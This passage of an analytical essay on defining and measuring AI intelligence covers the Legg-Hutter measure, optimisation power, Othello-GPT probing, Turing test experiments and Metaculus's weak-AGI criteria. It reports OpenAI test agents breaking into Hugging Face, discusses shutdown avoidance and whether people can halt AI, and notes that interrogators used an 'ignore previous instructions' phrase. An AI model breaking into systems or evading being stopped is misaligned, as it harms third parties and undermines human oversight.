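The complexities could change like this because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for mazes, the maze would be a very short program. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that determines which programs are short.

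The choice of machine matters more in the intelligence formula than it does for many other purposes. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. That fixed addition is negligible for very long descriptions. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as everyone used a simple reference machine.

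Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine makes that policy almost the most intelligent one possible. Hutter was also one of the measure's inventors.

The argument uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, the environment permanently stops giving rewards, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has an extremely short program and therefore carries nearly all the weight. An agent that acts then loses almost all the reward it could have received, so no other agent can score noticeably higher than the one that does nothing.

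The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, AIXI gets the highest score on a given reference machine. No real computer could run it, but it has a definite first action. Leike and Hutter give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI for the original machine then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

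Nobody would choose these machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require easy translation to and from an ordinary computer, but someone would then have to choose that computer. A rigged machine can also be close to a normal one. The machine that puts doing nothing within 0.001 of the top score needs only 10 extra bits to run a normal machine's programs.

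Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", which seems a little overstated. With any programming language that people actually use, a system that learns almost anything would presumably outscore one that only plays chess. But in closer comparisons, such as the one between the specialist and the generalist above, people who disagree about which tasks are basic can each pick a machine that supports their view.

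Majumdar's preprint *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the point to AGI. He argues that a claim that a system "is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker states the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure success, and how much computing power and time the system may use. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose the status. This can happen because the pass mark is a sharp cutoff. For example, if a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and succeeds on exactly 95%, it will fall below the mark if tasks it fails become slightly more common.

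### No exact score and no pass mark

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the score. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can determine whether a program that hasn't finished ever will. So K, the length of the shortest program, is uncomputable, and so is a sum that depends on K for infinitely many environments.

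Legg and Hutter accept this, because they meant to define intelligence rather than test for it. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it has no significant pattern, and nobody can check for every pattern. If we defined "random" as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They suggest estimating an agent's score by running it in a sample of environments, perhaps starting with those generated by the shortest programs. The testers would have to reset the agent each time, or it might learn the order of the tests.

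They can also rank some agents without calculating their scores. One of their simplest agents keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Because it can exploit some pattern in nearly every environment, it scores higher than an agent that always acts at random. It also scores higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which plays superbly but would miss even the simplest pattern in any other environment.

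An agent that remembers two steps instead of one does better still, because it can learn to alternate between two buttons. One that also looks two steps ahead can learn to use a playground slide. In the first cycle, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1/32, while climbing gives no reward but leads to one of 1/4 on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest unless a random action sends it up the ladder.

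This ranking is sensible, but the formula sets no threshold above which an agent counts as intelligent, and Legg and Hutter don't propose one. "Human level" wouldn't help much as a threshold, because they don't know where people belong on the scale. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

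Zero doesn't work as a cut-off either. Leike and Hutter point out that some environments give a reward whatever the agent does, so every agent scores above zero, even one that tries to fail.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the notation for their measure of intelligence with an environment where the agent's reward is 0 when it observes "cold", 1 when it observes "warm" and 0.3 when it observes "hot". A thermostat that could switch a heater on and off would do well there without learning anything. If "intelligent" means having some ability to achieve goals in some environments, the thermostat is intelligent, and so is every AI system on the market. That result is trivial because almost any system meets this definition. The measure becomes informative only when we compare scores or when someone defends a particular cut-off.

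### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different way to measure success at reaching goals in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post. Take all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent prefers them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. If n of the N possible outcomes are at least as good,

optimisation power = log₂(N / n) bits.

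*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later essay, gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the agent's power is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. The best outcome would have given it 3 bits. When outcomes are not equally likely, we use the probability of an outcome at least this good occurring without the agent's help. Each additional bit means that this probability is half as large.

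A thermostat also does well on this measure. Suppose a room without one is equally likely to end the hour at any of 32 temperatures. A thermostat that reliably produces the preferred temperature then has 5 bits of optimisation power, more than the agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it *wants* to land heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. He would treat something as an optimiser only if doing so improves our predictions, typically because we can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. This rules out the coin but doesn't seem to rule out the thermostat, because we can predict that the room will be at 20 degrees without knowing when someone will open a window or how often the heater will switch on.

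A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a stranger case, comparing two programs that each output ten million bits. In the first program's output, no two neighbouring bits are the same. The second program's output forms a pleasant song when played as a music file. Only two strings meet the first requirement (one starts with 0 and the other with 1), so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores lower, even though a beginner could write the first program in a few lines. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the trick at once. A mind that had to try strings at random would find it harder. This is a fair defence of the number as a measure of how small the target was, but it means that we can't tell from the number how much thinking anyone did.

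The total also grows with use. Another commenter considers a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, which scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, it scores 6 bits, though it is no better at solving it. One could divide the total by the number of attempts, but it is not obvious what counts as an attempt for a thermostat that runs all winter.

The most instructive case for debates about risk has a very low score. A commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The coin had about a one-half chance of not landing heads anyway, so the AI's optimisation power is about 1 bit, a fifth of the thermostat's.

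These bits measure optimisation power, and Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in some arbitrary domain. His definition of intelligence also requires efficiency and success across domains, so a thermostat, which has only one domain, hardly counts. Bits are a poor way to compare agents, because they depend on what would have happened by default, which somebody has to estimate. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, but ends without a satisfactory formula. In one version, adding a disaster with no chance of happening to the list of outcomes can push an agent's score as low as we like.

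### Holl's information-processing definition

Other definitions leave goals out. Holl (2024), in *The content intelligence*, argues that existing AI is intelligent but not lethal. He takes his definition from Ibragim Suleimenov and colleagues, who arrange information in a hierarchy. Single messages, such as a binary number, are at the bottom. Rules for working with messages, such as addition and multiplication, come next. Mathematics, which produces new rules, is above those, followed by the logic people use to prove theorems and then by science as a whole. Suleimenov and colleagues place intelligence above all of these. Holl concludes that intelligence is an information-processing system "capable of generating information processing systems" at a lower level of the hierarchy.

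He then looks for signs that AI systems do this. His main evidence concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. One move can change the colour of many discs, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, and they did not train it to win. It still produced legal moves with high accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that it did so even in parts of the game that were not in its training data, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating memorized games.

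To test whether the model kept track of the board internally, the researchers trained 64 probes, small separate networks that read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Each probe classified one square as black, white or blank. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports error rates of 26.2% on a model with random settings and 1.7% on the trained one. Because a probe is itself a trained network, it may account for some of the accuracy, but training the model removed most of the error.

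At first this worked only with fairly flexible probes. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the model's internal values, did little better than chance. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model represented each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, rather than as black or white. With those labels, linear probes could read the board too.

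A probe could still find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity, for instance so that it represented a black disc as white. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the internal board helps to cause the moves. This is good evidence, and the 2025 study found further support after training several larger kinds of language model on the game.

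Holl's other main example is a study by Li, Nye and Andreas of text adventure games. As he describes it, they gave a language model sentences such as "The key is in the treasure chest" and "You take the key". Using probes, they found internal representations of the chest and of "you", each recording whether it held the key, and these records changed from one sentence to the next. Holl concludes that AI is "to some extent, intelligent".

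### Whether the evidence fits, and whether a compiler would too

The Othello result shows that this kind of network can learn an internal model of a small world from text alone. It is weaker evidence about chatbots than Holl suggests, because Othello-GPT was a separate model trained only on Othello moves, not the smaller copy of ChatGPT he describes.

An internal board may also not meet Holl's definition, which requires a system to generate other systems that *process* information. A record of which squares are black is information, more like the binary number at the bottom of the hierarchy than the rules of addition above it. The mechanism that updates the record after each move does process information, but training produced that mechanism, and the finished model only runs it. The adventure game comes closer to meeting the definition, since the model starts a new record when it reads about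 a chest, but it has still generated only a record.

If this evidence is enough, a compiler should pass as well. A compiler is a program that turns the code a programmer has written into instructions a computer can run. It processes information, and its output is another information-processing system. For example, it can turn a calculator's source code into a working calculator. It even works from a higher level to a lower one, as programmers use those terms. The calculator itself fails because it only produces numbers.

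Holl could answer that a compiler creates nothing new, since the programmer has already decided what the calculator will do. Requiring a system to create something new is reasonable, but the definition doesn't include that requirement, and it would need careful wording because Othello-GPT didn't invent the rules of Othello either.

He could also use the hierarchy to set a stricter requirement. Suleimenov and colleagues place intelligence above science, so perhaps an intelligent system must be able to generate logic, mathematics and science, not just things lower in the hierarchy. This would exclude compilers and Othello-GPT, but it would also exclude most people, since hardly anyone has produced a new branch of mathematics.

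Holl's verdict is correct if "a lower level" means any lower level, but that reading puts chatbots in the same category as software from the 1950s. His evidence doesn't support the verdict if the phrase means all the lower levels.

### Tools that people can halt

Holl uses his verdict about intelligence to support his conclusion about danger. He classifies ChatGPT, Siri and recommendation algorithms as weak AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks people have set for them. He argues that such systems are tools and can't cause the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky fears, because people can turn them off.

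He doesn't expect strong AI to be dangerous either. In his view, all human motivation comes from the instincts for survival and reproduction. A machine did not evolve and has neither instinct, so a pure artificial intelligence would have no drive and would do nothing. If someone gave it a goal, it would become a tool again. Only "artificial life", which combines intelligence with something like instincts, might be a threat.

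Holl's argument is weakest in its treatment of intelligent tools. The orthogonality thesis does not require a goal to come from instinct, and the paperclip machine in the standard example gets its goal from the people who build it. Holl's intelligent tool, which has a goal that someone assigned, is therefore the kind of system the risk arguments are about. He knows the argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but he sets it aside because he thinks artificial intelligences will have no primary goals, even though by his own account weak AI does have them. He may still be right that no system of 2024 was capable enough for this to matter, but then people would have been safe because the systems had limited ability, not because they were tools.

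Whether people can halt a system is a separate, practical question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public. This single incident came nowhere near threatening humanity, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew they were responsible. The incident shows that people may be late in halting such systems, but it doesn't show that they can't halt them.

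An off switch supports Holl's argument only if someone can notice the problem, identify the system responsible and stop it before the damage is too great. People can normally do this with a thermostat. Whether they can do it with a more capable system depends on how fast it acts, how many copies are running and who is watching them. Holl's definition of intelligence covers none of these factors.

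## Passing for human, and the four tests for "weakly general AI"

Thermostats and compilers meet some definitions of intelligence, but they can't hold a conversation, so a conversational test is harder to pass. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed one in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then decides which is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell, the machine passes. Turing argued that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not.

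Turing left many of the rules open. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes a version in which the conversation can last as long as the interrogator wants and the human witness tries to help. Turing himself predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Later writers sometimes treat this forecast as a pass mark, which makes the test much easier than one requiring the machine to be as convincing as a person.

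### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tried the game on modern language models. They released their results in 2025 and the peer-reviewed version in May 2026. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

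The interrogator saw two chats side by side and knew that one was with a machine. Both witnesses tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator decided which witness was human and gave a reason. The games were short, with a median of eight messages.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played under two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also supplied recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also included two weaker opponents, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. If interrogators couldn't detect even ELIZA, they were probably guessing.

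A witness's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
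| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule makes passing easier in small experiments, because with only a few games even a bad imitator may not fall *significantly* short. To guard against this, they included ELIZA, which the same interrogators caught well over half the time, showing that they could detect a machine when it was bad enough. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt doesn't depend on this check, since interrogators who were merely guessing would not have chosen it as the human in 73% of games.

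But 73% is a strange score on a test of whether people can tell two things apart. An interrogator who knew about it could pick whichever witness seemed *less* human and be right nearly three times in four. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, by the logic of the test, a machine can do no better than 50%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the result might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that one of two real people might also seem more human than the other, and a machine could be like the more convincing one. This is a good defense of the claim that the machine can pass for a person, but it doesn't make the machine indistinguishable from the people in the experiment.

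### What a pass shows

GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when its instructions changed. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were presumably the same under both prompts, so the score depends heavily on other things. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, though it is much more capable by almost any other measure. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

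The interrogators mostly weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as a typo. Lack of knowledge was one of the most accurate reasons for calling a witness human, so a model has to withhold much of its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness instead of directly measuring intelligence. More precisely, they say, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and avoids fitting the interrogator's idea of an AI.

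They still reject the claim that using a persona prompt is cheating, because every program needs instructions, and without them the model would fail trivially, by admitting that it is an AI. They also point out that slang and typos can't fully explain the pass, since the machine has to be more convincing than the real person in about half of its games. It must at least follow the conversation and answer unexpected questions plausibly to do that.

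Passing is therefore reasonable evidence that a system has ordinary conversational ability. It is better evidence that the system can deceive people in short chats, which matters for fraud and manipulation whether or not anyone calls the system intelligent. It doesn't show that the system could learn a job or carry out a long plan. It also doesn't rule out a machine that merely looks up stored replies, a possibility philosophers have long raised as an objection to the test. Failing shows even less, since a machine could fail because it is better at arithmetic than a person would be.

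### Longer games and better judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with chats of exactly 15 minutes, because five minutes gives interrogators little time for questions. The repeat had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% and ELIZA 17%. The median conversation had 22 messages, and interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

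A study in Finland used still longer games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to struggle, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026, each of 36 participants questioned a person and the model for 30 to 100 minutes. Of their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way.

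"Up to 100 minutes" suggests a harder examination than the participants conducted. They asked about five questions each on average, and they were also answering someone else's questions during that time. The sample is small too. Segersven and Henttonen score the judges from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and the average was 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.97. With 36 judges, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

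0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97 / √36, or from −0.30 to 0.36.

A true score of 0.36 would mean that judges chose correctly about 68% of the time, if none were undecided. The study found no sign that Finnish judges could spot the model, but it couldn't have ruled out that they were fairly good at it.

It is more informative about *why* judges went wrong. In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of those 23 judgments were correct, while 15 were wrong and 6 undecided, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or for known weaknesses of language models. The result therefore depended partly on out-of-date beliefs about AI, and the same model might do worse once people know that it can write slang. (It also had some help with the form of its answers, since the software told it how long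 the human's answer was.)

The Finnish study also found that GPT-5.2 could apparently work out how to seem human, at least when asked. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own prompt, and it described a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, hesitates and avoids lists. This persona is similar to the one Jones and Bergen had chosen by experiment. The result weakens Bergen's suggestion, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear humanlike but perhaps could not work out what it takes to appear so.

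Other formats give less striking results. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly told real group discussions from ones written by language models 61% of the time, and length had no significant effect. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and colour estimation. The paper describes the gap between humans and AI as narrowing, not closed.

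These results don't show how the models would do against experts, which Jones and Bergen left to future work. They did find that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at the game. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a first round to find the most accurate judges and a second in which only those judges face the machines. Such judges might do well, since interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. But few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

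### The four conditions on Metaculus

Passing a Turing test is only one of Metaculus' four conditions for weakly general AI. A user named Anthony opened the question on 18 January 2020, and well over a thousand people have since forecast when a system will qualify. To do so, a "single unified software system" must be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do. The conditions in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) are, in close paraphrase:

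- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, on which people also score at least 90%.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work only from images of the pages and have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
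- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

These tests are unusually specific operational definitions of a weak threshold. An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, referred to AGI itself in its title, so people citing old Metaculus forecasts for "AGI" may mean this question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of a separate, harder question about the first "general AI system". Those criteria include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio as well as text, in which adversarial judges deliberately ask demanding questions.

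### Conversation and pronouns

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest with a silver award for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text-only conversation. No program won the silver award before the contest stopped in 2019, so there is no longer a panel to judge whether one would. Jones and Bergen's experiment is close to what the condition describes, and both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 beat real people in it.

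Loebner judges were there to catch machines and might have had more practice than a Prolific worker, so a sceptic can fairly doubt whether the "reliably" condition is met. But two hours of adversarial questioning is a requirement of the harder question, not the weak one.

A Winograd schema tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder. If "long" is replaced with "short", "it" becomes the van. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know something about ladders and vans. A reader who guesses between the two will be right about 50% of the time.

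The original set had fewer than 300 of these problems, and models could sometimes solve them using accidental patterns in the wording. WinoGrande is a much larger set whose makers removed many of the problems that could be solved this way. People score about 94% on it. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on the original problems, but only 77.7% on WinoGrande, even after seeing some worked examples. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Later that year, Google reported 90.9% for its model PaLM 2, just above the 90% threshold.

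That seems enough to meet the condition. The remaining doubt is whether "robust" also means that the system must not have seen the answers, since the problems have been public for years and could be in its training text. A test with newly written problems would easily resolve this, and it would be surprising if the strongest models of 2026 failed it.

### Ten exam papers

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile. That is well above the 75th percentile, which was a score of about 600 in 2016. Later models have solved far harder mathematics, so the score itself is no longer in doubt.

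The conditions attached to the score are harder to meet. OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them, but Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the exam pages alone. Later models read images well, so repeating the test in that form would be easy. The main obstacle is the limit on training data. SAT papers and practice questions are all over the web, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten exams. Its makers may not know how many it has seen, and outsiders can't count them.

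The limit is presumably meant to stop a system from passing by memorising old questions. It is strict, since a diligent student might work through ten practice papers before the exam. To check whether a model can do this kind of mathematics, a new exam of the same difficulty would work better than a count of old ones. But Metaculus chose the count, so on a literal reading a model can solve every problem and still not qualify.

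### Montezuma's Revenge

In this 1984 game, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid full of ladders, locked doors and things that kill him. It is unusually hard for learning programs because points are rare. The explorer has to climb down, cross the room and avoid a rolling skull to collect even the first key. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so if it learns only from points, it has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which played many other games at human level, scored zero on this one.

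Specialised programs eventually did much better. In 2018 OpenAI rewarded a program for reaching screens that it couldn't yet predict, which gave it a reason to explore without points. Its best run found all 24 rooms. The Metaculus condition, however, also limits practice. At 60 frames a second,

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames.

OpenAI's standard runs in that work used about 2 billion frames, roughly ninety times the 100-hour allowance. A person can get to know the game in far less time than that, so the allowance is generous for a person, but it was very tight for the programs of 2018.

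A language model would approach the game differently, because it has already learned what keys and ladders are from its training text, which probably includes walkthroughs that list the rooms. The condition limits how long the system plays but not how much of its training text is about the game. That gap is odd given the strict limit on SAT papers, because a model that followed a memorised map would not show much ability to learn.

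Speed is another problem. Atari programs commonly choose an action every four frames, or 5.4 million times in 100 hours. A model that took one second per choice would need about two months, and the game would have to pause for each choice. Without pauses, the model would have to choose 15 times a second. A harness could reduce the number of choices by letting the model plan several moves at once, but people will disagree about how much of the playing the harness did.

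GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 make success at Montezuma's Revenge more plausible, but those games are turn-based, unlike Montezuma's Revenge. A strong model might well explore all 24 rooms within the allowed amount of play, but the condition remains unproven until someone publishes a run along with the number of frames used and a description of the harness.

### Mollick's claim that only the game is left

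Ethan Mollick, who judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met his own definition of AGI, argued in February 2026 that models had already passed most of the four tests, Blockchain.News reported. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he said in March that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schema test and GPT-4 the SAT test, which left only the Atari game.

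He is right that the first three are no longer beyond AI, but the details are less reliable. GPT-3 scored below 90% even on the easier Winograd set and fell more than 12 points short on WinoGrande, so a later model should get the credit. The Blockchain.News account also gives the SAT condition as "approximately 75%" accuracy. Metaculus requires the 75th *percentile*, a score at least as good as that of three quarters of students, and the share of questions this takes depends on the exam. GPT-4 appears to meet either standard, leaving aside the limit on training data.

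Crediting three different models is a more serious problem, because Metaculus asks for one unified system. To exclude a bundle of separate specialist systems, it requires that the system be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. GPT-3 could not process an image of an exam page. GPT-4.5 had the best Turing result, but Jones and Bergen could not include it in their own 15-minute replication. GPT-5 is a better candidate, since it passed that replication, reads images and can do mathematics beyond the SAT. However, no single published evaluation has put it, or a successor, through all four tests.

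The Metaculus question was open when Mollick made his claim, and was still open on 26 July 2026. Metaculus can resolve it after a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. A company could presumably settle it with a few weeks of work, but has little commercial reason to publish a record of its model playing a game from 1984.

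### Why the forecast date moved later

Models improved considerably between August 2025 and July 2026, but the median forecast moved to a date 16 months later. In the first half of 2025, it had moved to an earlier date.

| Copy of the question | Median forecast | Wait from that day |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 months |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
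| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

The median can move later simply because time passes, even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic. In August 2025 the forecasters put 25% of their probability on dates before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. The question hadn't resolved by then, which ruled out those dates and left 64% of the probability. The new median should be the date by which the old forecast reached 68%, which is the 36% already ruled out plus half of the remaining 64%. That date is around July 2029.

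A forecaster who had learned nothing in those eleven months except that the question was still open should therefore have moved their median from April 2027 to about the middle of 2029. The actual median moved only to August 2028, which suggests that the forecasters had become more optimistic. This calculation is rough. The probability was likely denser near 2027 than near 2030, which would make the mid-2029 date somewhat too late. Some forecasters also never update their forecasts, which can leave probability on dates that have already passed. Even so, the later median isn't good evidence that forecasters thought AI progress had slowed.

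The question's particular conditions may have mattered too. Better models mostly added evidence on tests that earlier models had already passed or nearly passed. They couldn't reduce the number of SAT papers in the training data, and they didn't lead anyone to publish a run of Montezuma's Revenge. A forecaster could reasonably think that AI was improving fast and that the question would still stay open for years because nobody would bother to settle it.

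We can't tell from the medians alone how much weight forecasters gave to this, and their public comments help little. In October 2025, the two "key factors" with the most votes on Anthony's question were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

The verdicts below apply to the conditions as Metaculus worded them and are based on evidence up to July 2026. "Arguably met" means that a system has reached the required performance, but whether it met a condition on how it did so is disputed or unchecked.

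| Condition | Best evidence | Obstacle to a clean verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test at Loebner Silver level | GPT-4.5 won 73% of five-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59% of 15-minute games | Both needed a persona prompt, and the judges were not experts | Arguably met |
| 90% on robust Winograd schemas | PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on WinoGrande | The problems were public before training | Met |
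| 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored around the 89th percentile | Page images only, and fewer than ten SAT exams in training | Arguably met |
| All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | A specialised program found them in 2018 | A budget of 21.6 million frames, against about 2 billion in that program's standard runs | Not shown |
| One unified system for all four | GPT-5 and its successors are plausible candidates | The evidence comes from several different models | Not shown |

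## Inferring general intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They don't rely on any single test, which avoids the problem that a question depending on four fixed tests can stay open simply because nobody runs one of them. Instead, they reason about language models as we reason about other people. We talk to someone, see which problems they can solve, and at some point conclude that they are intelligent.

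Philosophers raised objections within days, many in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

### The argument in steps

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This takes breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in them.
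2. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have enough breadth and depth, and a pocket calculator doesn't.
3. We should not demand more of a machine than we demand of an individual person.
4. We infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
5. Current language models behave in ways that would easily convince us if a person did the same.
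6. General intelligence is the best explanation of that behaviour, so these models have it.

The third step removes several common objections. According to Johnson, the four researchers hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, humanlike thinking, or superintelligence. No person is perfect, omniscient or superintelligent, and the human brain may be only one way to build a mind.

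For the fifth step they sort the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | Typical evidence | Have current models reached it, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

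The expert tier is more than we ask of people, since hardly anyone could win an olympiad medal and also solve PhD-level problems in several fields. Few people reach the third tier, so the argument doesn't require systems to reach it.

The evidence came from more than one model, which was also a problem for Metaculus' conditions. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, while an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini achieved the gold-medal result that a commenter on Leiter Reports cites. This is probably a small problem by late 2026, because the strongest models can both hold a conversation and do difficult mathematics, but someone making the argument carefully would name one system that can do both.

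### The claims of 2023

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft presented GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites their paper as the explicit statement of the view that language models have a form of general intelligence.

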